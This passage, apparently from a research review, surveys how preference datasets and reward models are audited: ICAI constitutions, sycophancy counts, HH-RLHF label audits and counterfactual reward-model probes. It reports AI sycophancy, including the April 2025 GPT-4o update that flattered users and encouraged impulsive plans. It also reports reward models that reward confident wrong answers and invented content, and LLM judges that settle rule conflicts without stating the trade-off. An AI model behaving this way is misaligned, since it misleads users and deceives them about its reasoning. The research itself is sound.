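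The researchers used six language models on each of AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM, which makes 18 configurations. Each constitution had 30 principles. The table gives the average reconstruction accuracy on held-out pairs for ICAI and a revised method called ICAI+.

| Executor | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
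| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With ICAI's principles, the LLM judge and majority vote chose the same response in only 73% of pairs. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the averages imply that the judge was right in about 57% of those pairs and the vote in 43%. The judge must be adding something the votes lack, such as a better sense of which principle matters or preferences that it happens to share with annotators.

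The prompt allows both. It asks which response is "better overall" based on the principles, whereas Findeis and colleagues' prompt told the judge to choose at random if no principle applied. Clifford and colleagues don't report results for a judge without a constitution, so we can't tell how much of the 64.5% the principles contributed. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o recovered 64% of the labels with 30 principles. In the earlier study, it recovered 73% without any principles, although on different pairs and with a different prompt.

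Part of the gap between the executors comes from how the researchers picked the principles. They added whichever principle most improved majority vote on the training pairs, which favours principles that fit a few pairs by luck. In one configuration, about half of the 30 principles applied to no more than two of the 520 training pairs. ICAI's usual filter would have removed these. Majority vote recovered 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of the held-out ones. When the researchers ranked principles as ICAI does, by right votes minus wrong votes, the judge's lead over majority vote shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4.

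The trees did no better than majority vote, partly because a single tree is poorly suited to counting votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that, when d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly. For 29 principles that is 16,384 endpoints, far more than 800 training pairs can support, so a small tree has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest.

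### When principles conflict

Suppose a user asks whether a landlord can demand 60 days' notice. Response A says "No, 30 days is always enough." Response B is longer, and explains that the answer depends on the lease and on local law. A constitution has three principles:

| "Select the response that is ..." | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| more concise | 58% | A |
| more confident | 56% | A |
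| more accurate | 66% | B |

A wins the majority vote two to one, but B wins the priority vote because the accuracy principle has the best record. An LLM judge would probably also pick B, since it is likely to penalize a false legal claim more than a long answer. But the constitution doesn't rank accuracy above brevity and confidence combined, so someone who reads these three principles still can't tell whether the dataset rewards confident mistakes.

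Language models often settle such conflicts without explanation. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the exact result of each comparison on five criteria. The instructions prohibited majority voting and required the models to abstain if each response was better on some criterion. All six were correct on every case without a conflict, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and all of these choices followed the majority.

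Models that reason before answering follow the rule much better. In a related test with three such models, Pan and colleagues found only two violations in 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made none in 400 conflicts when it had the responses themselves and the explicit rule. Without a rule for conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of these it didn't state the trade-off it had made. Better models can therefore follow a complete rule, but ICAI's constitutions are incomplete, so a strong judge still has to supply the missing part.

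### Different readings of the same principle

The annotator's votes also depend on which model is used. Clifford and colleagues took 60 of ICAI's principles, ten from each discoverer, and had all six models apply them to the same pairs. Two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both applied it, they voted for the same response 72% of the time. One model repeating the task gave the same answer 87% of the time on whether a principle applied and about 80% of the time on the vote.

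Much of the disagreement between models is therefore noise that would appear with a single model too. One weak model, GPT-5.4 nano, also lowers the average agreement. It agreed with the others on only about 66% of votes, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on about 79%. Those three may each agree with themselves more often than the 80% average, so they could still differ in how they interpret some principles. But the results don't show that capable models generally interpret principles in very different ways.

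People also apply the same criteria differently. In MultiPref, four human annotators rated each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and chose the better response overall. Pan and colleagues looked at cases where one response was rated better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used an annotator's own ratings, that annotator had rejected the higher-rated response in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average ratings of the other three annotators, the annotator had rejected it in 28.8%.

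The 0.6% figure probably makes the result look better than it is, because people may adjust their ratings to fit their overall choice. Even so, a principle such as "select the more truthful response" can be correct for every annotator and still predict their choices badly if the annotators disagree about which response is more truthful.

### Rewriting the principles

ICAI+ changes how the discoverer produces principles. The annotator tries each candidate on up to 100 training pairs, and the program drops it early if it rarely applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If it is right roughly 55% to 65% of the time, the discoverer rewrites it using pairs where it succeeded and pairs where it failed. Rewriting tends to add exceptions. For example, under one of the resulting principles, the better response gives specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity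 or a simplified format".

The new principles apply to many more pairs. For GPT-4o on Arena, a principle applied to 76% of training pairs on average, up from 13%. Majority vote improved by 3.9 points and the LLM judge by 1.0, which left them almost level. They agreed on 78% of pairs, up from 73%. Agreement between different models' votes hardly changed, rising from 72% to 73%.

A team that uses ICAI+ can therefore replace the LLM judge with a simple count and lose little accuracy. The team can then trace each label to the principles counted in its favor. Rewriting the principles appears to help beyond filtering them, since ten rewritten principles did better by majority vote than ten that had passed the filter unchanged.

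It is less clear that the new principles are better explanations. Several of those printed for AlpacaEval come close to "select the better response". One is a preference for "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". If many of the 30 principles are this vague, majority vote will agree with the LLM judge because both reflect the same model's preferences. Flipping the labels would be a good way to check this, but Clifford and colleagues didn't try it.

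A model that rewrites principles may also shift them towards its own standard. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports this drift when models revised grading rubrics, across three models, three sets of constraints on the revision and three datasets. ICAI+ offers some protection because the rewritten principle has to fit labelled examples. The protection is weakest where the model's judgements already match most of the labels, as GPT-4o's do on AlpacaEval.

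### Several constitutions for one dataset

Clifford and colleagues give an example from PRISM of two very different constitutions that fit the labels about equally well. Findeis and colleagues relate this to the Rashomon effect in statistics. ICAI produced both constitutions, one using DeepSeek and the other using GPT-4o mini. With an LLM judge as the executor, DeepSeek's constitution recovered 65.7% of the held-out labels and GPT-4o mini's recovered 66.0%.

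The first ten principles in the two lists have almost nothing in common. DeepSeek's include expressing understanding of the user's concern and following the requested format. GPT-4o mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving advice on cash flow, and not mentioning "previous recipe failures". A reader would get a very different idea of what PRISM participants wanted depending on which list they saw.

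The researchers chose this example because the accuracies matched, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Without the judge, DeepSeek's principles recovered 65.2% of the labels by majority vote, while GPT-4o mini's recovered only 60.8%. GPT-4o mini's own preferences as a judge probably made up for weak principles. A second executor can therefore help choose between constitutions that look equally accurate, although it can't show that either contains the participants' reasons.

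Reconstruction accuracy remains the usual measure of success. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) replaces ICAI's single explanation of each choice with a debate between several personas, and derives principles from their arguments. On two creative-writing benchmarks, this predicted preferences better on average than other principle-based methods, and LLM annotators preferred its constitutions. A debate may well produce reasons that one explanation would miss, but it also produces more arguments for a choice that somebody has already made. Neither the predictive accuracy nor the annotators' preference shows that the method would recover a planted rule.

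*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares ICAI with a method that learns principles from people's stated reasons and values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the constitution based on stated reasons. This is a good argument for using that constitution to guide a model, but it doesn't show that the constitution describes the data better, since people could prefer it because it leaves out biases in the labels.

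Clifford and colleagues recommend reporting the discoverer, annotator and executor along with any constitution. They also suggest that people first read the pairs whose labels change with the executor or the annotator, because a principle may be too vague or two principles may conflict.

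## Audits by people and counts of features chosen in advance

Researchers have two older ways to inspect preference data. They can read pairs of responses, which Clifford and colleagues recommend for labels that depend on the executor. They can also choose features in advance, such as length or agreement with the user, and measure whether preferred responses have more of them. Neither method finds unexpected features automatically, but the second lets researchers check for rare features, such as flattery, that a sparse autoencoder is likely to miss.

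### Counts of length and style

In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra measured an average of 956 characters for preferred responses and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of less than 2%. Sentiment and politeness had almost no correlation with the label (0.017 and −0.007).

These figures almost certainly include the conversation before the response. HH-RLHF stores that conversation twice, once with the preferred response and once with the rejected one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted the final responses separately and found that they average about 70 tokens, after 155 tokens of earlier conversation. The shared text makes a 16-character difference look smaller than it is, and it can hide differences in tone. It may also explain why Oprea and Bâra found refusals in 72–73% of both preferred and rejected responses, even though nearly three quarters of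 the dataset is ordinary requests for help.

The table gives average response lengths in tokens for the training data. The last row follows from the other two.

| Part of HH-RLHF | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 160,800 pairs | 72.7 | 69.6 | +4% |
| Helpfulness (118,263) | 84.7 | 76.5 | +11% |
| Harmlessness (42,537) | 39 | 50 | −22% |

Preferred responses were longer when crowdworkers asked for help and shorter when they tried to provoke bad behaviour. Combining the two parts of the data hides most of this difference and can also hide preferences about refusals.

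In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied three preference datasets and found that rewarding a model for response length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. The models they trained are old and small by current standards.

Chatbot Arena began to correct for length and formatting in August 2024. Its "style control" adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

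P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·d)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, d contains the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, and γ contains a weight for each. Length had by far the largest weight, and some small models, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking after the correction. The corrected ranking estimates which model voters would prefer if the responses had the same style. The correction can be too large, since a response may be longer because it covers more of what the user asked.

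### Scoring agreement with the user

A program can count words, but someone has to judge whether a response agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave this job to GPT-4. It compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, without seeing which response the crowdworker had preferred. Each feature φ was 1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were similar. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

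P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The regression was Bayesian, so it started from an assumption about the weights α and updated that assumption with the data. The starting assumption put every weight very close to zero, so a feature needed a lot of evidence to get a large weight.

No single feature moved a response's probability of winning more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the most predictive features. It still ranked near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature, although being authoritative sometimes ranked higher. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

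Together, the features predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out labels, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters (roughly 72%). This is a strong result given that WIMHF's features captured only 30% of what a reward model could learn from HH-RLHF, though the two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different subsets and measures, and GPT-4 could read the prompt. Some of Sharma and colleagues' features, such as "relevant", "informative" and "better written", are also close to judgments of which response is better, so part of the 71.3% may come from GPT-4's own preferences. This matters less for the result on agreement, because including those features holds general quality roughly fixed.

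A bigger problem is that GPT-4 was asked to judge agreement by which response better fitted the user's preferences and beliefs, regardless of whether the beliefs were true. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a lentil curry fits their preferences better than a steak, but suggesting it isn't sycophantic. The study shows that crowdworkers rewarded agreement, though some of that agreement was just a matter of answering the request well.

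Telling the model which response won makes a fixed list of features much less informative. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o which response had won in each pair from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and asked which of 25 features had probably decided the label. GPT-4o had to choose one feature from each of five groups, including style, tone and harmlessness, so a response that lost only because of a factual error would still get an explanation based on tone. The researchers also used the list to track a model as it was repeatedly trained on its own newly labelled responses, and found that the mix of features drifted further from the original data. This use is easier to defend, because a bias that stays the same in every round would not by itself produce a drift.

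### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a grader that first assesses whether the user is right. A language model sorted each user claim into one of seven categories, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, then placed the response on a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

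The researchers graded conversations that contained at least one claim. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the other one. The last column is the difference in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
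| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

In Arena, exactly one response agreed inappropriately in about 20% of these pairs, and voters chose that response 55% of the time. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 15% and 58%. Feedback Forensics found a much lower share of pairs in Arena (5%), but it included conversations without any claim, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted responses that merely left an error uncorrected.

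They conclude that annotators have no general taste for flattery and prefer agreement mainly where it is often appropriate. The averages support this, but the detailed Arena results fit it less well. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim, and by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. For those invalid claims, the figure was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters are often judging responses about their own behaviour, which might explain the difference. These breakdowns are less precise than the averages because a category could contain as few as about 100 pairs, which would give a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

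The preference for agreement also varied with the user's attitude and the stakes. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to disagreement, Arena voters favoured the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. Users who seemed hostile to disagreement generally showed a stronger preference for validation. From low to high stakes, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

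These differences are not adjusted for length or quality, and a response that validates the user may also be longer or more useful. Sharma and colleagues controlled for other features but did not account for whether the user was right. A regression that accounted for both would be better evidence than either study.

The grader matched the majority label on 92% of 299 examples that three of the researchers had labelled, and on 93% of 99 examples with labels agreed by five experts. But when three language models graded the same 28,402 responses from HH-RLHF and Arena, their judgments of inappropriate agreement matched only moderately, with a kappa between 0.39 and 0.52. The main grader flagged 42% of responses and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%. Ordinary conversations are probably harder to judge than the validation examples. All three models rated preferred responses as more agreeable on average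 in every dataset, so the averages are much more reliable than the judgment of any one pair.

### Confidence

The best-known studies of confidence concern models that are now old. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors annotators noticed. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference datasets and found that annotators were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

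More recent results are less uniform. The preference for confidence was small in Feedback Forensics, and in WIMHF its direction depended on the dataset. The result from Hosking and colleagues also makes the other studies harder to interpret. If a confident tone hides errors, an annotator can choose a confident wrong answer while trying to choose the accurate one. Asking the annotator to rate accuracy separately would not reveal the problem, because the tone would influence that rating too.

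### Reading 4,200 conversations

Chehbouni and colleagues read part of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, in which the less harmful response is the preferred one. The researchers read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories. They then drew a random 10% of the data, about 4,200 conversations, and coded the preferred version of each themselves:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
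- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or didn't understand.
- 43.7% were harmful. The model answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority group.

Comparing preferred and rejected responses would be unlikely to reveal the third figure. If both responses help with a crime and one is slightly milder, a description method may correctly report that people prefer the milder one, but a reader could easily assume that the preferred responses were safe. In one pair that the researchers printed, only the last reply differed, and both versions were toxic.

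Reading also showed that the prompts varied widely. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined to get more varied conversations. The dataset has no label for severity, so a preference about alphabet soup counts as much in training as one about violence.

The audit can't show what the labels reward, because the researchers coded only the preferred responses. They suggest that crowdworkers chose failed responses over toxic ones. This is plausible and fits the finding that preferred responses in this part of the data are about a fifth shorter. But if 44.5% of the rejected responses were also failures, the labels would show no overall preference for failure. The researchers could have checked this by coding both responses in even a few hundred pairs.

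Some evidence suggests that a model can pick up the failures. The researchers trained one GPT-2 model on all of HH-RLHF and another on the helpfulness part alone. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the first model's outputs on safety test prompts and 0.1% of the second's. Some of the apologies were for not understanding the question, even though the harmlessness data was meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

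### What reading costs and how far coders agree

The researchers coded most conversations only once, because the conversations were long and the researchers did the coding themselves. They don't report how many hours it took. At half a minute per conversation, coding 4,200 conversations once would take 35 hours, and coding the whole harmlessness part once would take about 350.

To measure agreement, they coded 400 conversations a second time. The two codings matched in about 70% of cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.50). The totals barely changed, with 184 unhelpful conversations in one round and 183 in the other. The percentages therefore probably describe the dataset fairly, at least by these researchers' standards, but a single coder's decision is a poor basis for deleting a particular record. For example, the coders disagreed about whether it was harmful or acceptable for the model to say it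 would rather the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational.

The researchers also trained a classifier on their codes to label the rest of the data automatically. It was right on 81% of harmful conversations and 79% of unhelpful ones, but only 52% of acceptable ones, which are the smallest category and the one models were supposed to learn from the dataset. A current language model would probably do better, but researchers would still need human codes to check it against.

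WIMHF's use of written explanations from annotators is another way to get human evidence, but few datasets include such explanations.

### Searching for contradictory labels

An audit can be much cheaper if people or models read only the suspicious pairs. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF for labels that conflict with those of similar conversations. The search takes four steps:

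1. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads a pair, and the program records the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.
2. The model reads the pair again with a similar pair and its label as an example. The program does this for each of the 15 most similar pairs and averages the change in log-probability.
3. The program compares this average with the averages for the neighbouring pairs and flags the most extreme 8,500. A large fall suggests that the label conflicts with its neighbours. A large rise usually means that the label was so improbable at first that almost any example helped.
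4. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that lowered its probability most, and decides whether either label is wrong.

The first three steps took less than ten hours of computing on one graphics processor. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the cases it read, for a total of 3,873 flawed records. In some, the crowdworker had preferred an evasive answer to a useful one, and in others, harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

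Gemini found fault with 32% of the flagged pairs and 15% of pairs chosen at random. By this measure, the full HH-RLHF dataset would contain about 24,000 faulty labels, most of which the search missed, so the figure of 3,873 is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

It's also unclear how many of the 3,873 records are really errors, because no person checked them. On the test data, the researchers had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs as Gemini. All three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs. Of the 191 errors Gemini had confirmed, both other models confirmed 38. At the same rate, all three would confirm about 770 of the 3,873 records in the training data.

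Song and colleagues found that these labels conflict with the rest of the dataset. A model they trained with DPO on all the pairs ranked 71% of a clean comparison group in the recorded order, but only 41% of the confirmed contradictions. An annotator with unusual but sincere preferences would produce the same pattern, so the conflict doesn't show that the labels are wrong. Someone auditing Community Alignment, for example, could treat the choices of the minority who prefer prose to lists as errors. The audit is more convincing for cases like a dangerous instruction preferred to a refusal, which are harder to explain by taste.

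Repairing the labels helped only a little. A model trained on the repaired data predicted 68.96% of the original test labels, compared with 68.45% for one trained on the unrepaired data. The difference is about 44 pairs out of 8,535, with one training run for each version. Deleting every flagged pair without consulting Gemini gave 68.79%, so most of the gain may not depend on Gemini's judgment.

### Recording the grounds for a label

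All these audits are attempts to reconstruct reasons that nobody recorded. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) proposes recording the reasons during labelling. A language model fills in ten fixed attributes for each prompt and response, including the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from 4 for helpful compliance to 0 for harmful compliance. The response with the higher verdict is preferred, and a tie produces no label.

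Suppose that a user asks for steps to make a dangerous chemical, and one response refuses while the other gives the steps. The label depends on the topic that the model recorded:

| Recorded topic | Verdict on the refusal | Verdict on the steps | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | justified refusal (3) | harmful compliance (0) | the refusal |
| Benign | unjustified refusal (1) | helpful compliance (4) | the steps |

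A single wrong attribute reverses the label. An auditor can trace the mistake to the topic, correct it, and recompute every label for that prompt without running the language model again. With an ordinary label, the auditor would see only that the dangerous response won. Lyu and Rahmani also used a logic solver to check that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts.

The record doesn't guarantee that the attributes are right or the rules sensible. If a response explains a safe alternative to a dangerous procedure without refusing, the model may record that it contains substantive information. The rules can't distinguish that information from dangerous instructions, so they would count the response as harmful compliance. The model also failed to produce usable attributes for 8 of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Such prompts get no label, so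 the dataset would lose some of the cases where a good label matters most.

This method makes labels easy to inspect largely by removing people from the process. Length and flattery are not among the ten attributes. The model records whether a response contains warnings or disclaimers, but no rule uses this. The labels therefore can't favour any of these features directly, but they could still favour them by accident, for example because refusals tend to be short. Lyu and Rahmani built only 465 training pairs, all about safety, where rules are easier to write than for humour or clarity.

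### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) is a rare description of user feedback going wrong in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI did not publish the feedback data or an experiment that isolated its effect, so its account, though good evidence of what it concluded, is weaker evidence of how much the buttons contributed.

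A user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one response, whereas the preference pairs in HH-RLHF and Arena come from comparing two. A user who receives confident praise for a bad plan may never see a response that points out the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preference pairs reward inappropriate agreement only slightly, but this doesn't rule out a larger effect in thumbs-up feedback.

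Before releasing the model, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, which looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related behaviour. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the test results and the users' response.

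## Probing reward models for what they learned to score highly

Researchers can rarely ask annotators what they would have chosen if one response had been slightly more confident. But a reward model trained on the same labels can score any text, so researchers can change one attribute of a response and see whether the score changes. These tests are also useful for predicting the effects of training, because reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even if no annotator wanted it.

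### Rewriting one attribute

If a reward model scores confident responses above hedged ones, the cause may be length or accuracy, because ordinary confident and hedged responses differ in those too. Researchers therefore test reward models on counterfactual pairs, in which the second response is a rewrite of the first. Usually a language model writes it, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else.

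Language models don't follow such instructions perfectly. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos as well, whichever attribute it is rewriting. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to three answers about the capital of Australia:

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I think the capitol of Australia is Canberra. | 1.0 |
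| Rewritten to be confident | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 2.2 |
| Rewritten again to be hedged | I think the capital of Australia is Canberra. | 1.7 |

The confident version scores 1.2 points more than the original, which gives it a 77% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. But the rewrite also corrected the spelling of "capitol". The last two versions differ only in confidence, and the more confident one scores 0.5 points more, which gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. The other 0.7 points came from the spelling correction.

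RATE therefore rewrites every response twice and compares the two rewrites, ignoring the original. Reber and colleagues prove that the average difference is the true effect of the attribute under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption. Changing the length may not, because a model tends to add information when it lengthens a response and remove it when it shortens one. If so, the unintended changes don't cancel when the two rewrites are compared.

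Unintended changes are common in rewrites. When the researchers rewrote HH-RLHF responses twice, first reversing their sentiment and then restoring it, the reward scores did not return to their original distribution.

### Five attributes and the data behind them

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide the closest link between a dataset's features and a reward model's. They tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs from several sources. They used RATE's double rewrite to make 100 counterfactual pairs for each of five attributes, and three people judged each pair.

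- **Length.** The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%.
- **Structure.** The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much.
- **Jargon.** The reward models chose the more technical version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models chose the version with many broad claims and few specifics about 61% of the time. The researchers judged these pairs themselves, because the questions were about their own field, and they disagreed with the reward models in more than half of them.
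- **Sycophancy.** People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often.

On jargon, the reward models matched people's choices less well than the two percentages suggest. They disagreed with people in more than 50% of pairs, while independent choices at those rates would have led to disagreement in about 49%. The reward models' choices therefore did not help predict when people found jargon acceptable.

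The sycophancy result is reassuring for these reward models but not for LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge could add a preference for flattery that the annotators did not have.

The length pairs show how hard it is to change only one attribute. In the printed example, the short version states three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. The reward models may have scored it higher because of the information. People still preferred the short version, so they did disagree with the reward models, though the cause is uncertain.

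To find where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The labels probably favour jargon slightly because it accompanies expertise in real responses, but people dislike it when nothing else changes. The reward models' preference for jargon fell between that of the labels and that of people.

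The training labels don't explain the reward models' preference for length as clearly. In the training pairs, length correlated with the labels about as much as it did with people's choices between the rewritten versions, and those people mostly rejected the longer version. The reward models may have learned the preference from something that accompanies length, or inherited it from the language models they were trained from.

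Changing the data gives better evidence than these correlations. The researchers took pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by only 3 points for length, too little to distinguish from chance, and rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. So few pairs can evidently change some of these preferences a lot, but penalising an attribute that people like makes the reward model worse.

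### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the newer Skywork-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. The short correct answers averaged 171 words, the long correct ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length,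 and seem to have overcorrected.

One of these newer models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, still tends to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score. That could be because longer responses there are often better. The controlled test suggests that this model penalises padding, even though a correlation across ordinary responses would suggest that it rewards length.

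All five reward models were biased against uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it began with "The answer is..." than when the same answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt.

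| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose the right answer when the user suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |

The DeBERTa model answered all its questions correctly without help, but a correct suggestion reduced its accuracy to 60%. Any suggestion seems to make it less accurate, which isn't quite the same as deferring to the user. The Allen Institute's model is a clearer case of sycophancy because it almost always follows a correct suggestion and usually follows a wrong one.

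Fein and colleagues also report two new biases in reward models. The first is a preference for answers in certain positions. When they moved the correct answer among options A to D, the results varied by 2% to 28%. The second is sensitivity to the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how probable each response was under one language model compared with the others in a panel of ten, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in either direction, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This sensitivity would be hard to find with a list of attributes such as length and tone, because no single word describes it.

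### What a linear correction removes

Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the prompt and response as a vector h. If it represents hedging as one direction in that space, removing the direction should remove the bias. Fein and colleagues average the vectors of hedged answers, subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scale the result to length one to get a direction p. The corrected vector is

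h_new = h − α(p·h)p

where p·h measures how far h points in the hedging direction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. The reward model then scores h_new as usual, without any retraining.

This worked for length and uncertainty, and for position in three of the five models. With the uncertainty correction, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, as they should. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% with this correction and fell to 69.3% with the length correction.

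The strength of the correction matters. In a related test, the researchers labelled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label the reward model scored highest correlated with the model's accuracy. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preferences for confidence were apparently already tied to whether it was right, so the correction removed useful information.

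The correction worked poorly on sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. This is unsurprising, since a direction for "agrees with the user" doesn't encode whether the user is right. Counts of agreement in preference data have the same limitation. Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to model style as resistant to the correction.

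### Explanations that have to pass a test

All these tests start from an attribute that someone suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. They found that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model favoured responses with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for, and responses with invented content.

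*RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), trains a language model to write such explanations. It works in four steps:

1. The explainer reads two responses and learns which one the reward model scored higher. It proposes several behaviours that might account for the difference, such as restating the user's situation.
2. For each behaviour, another language model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
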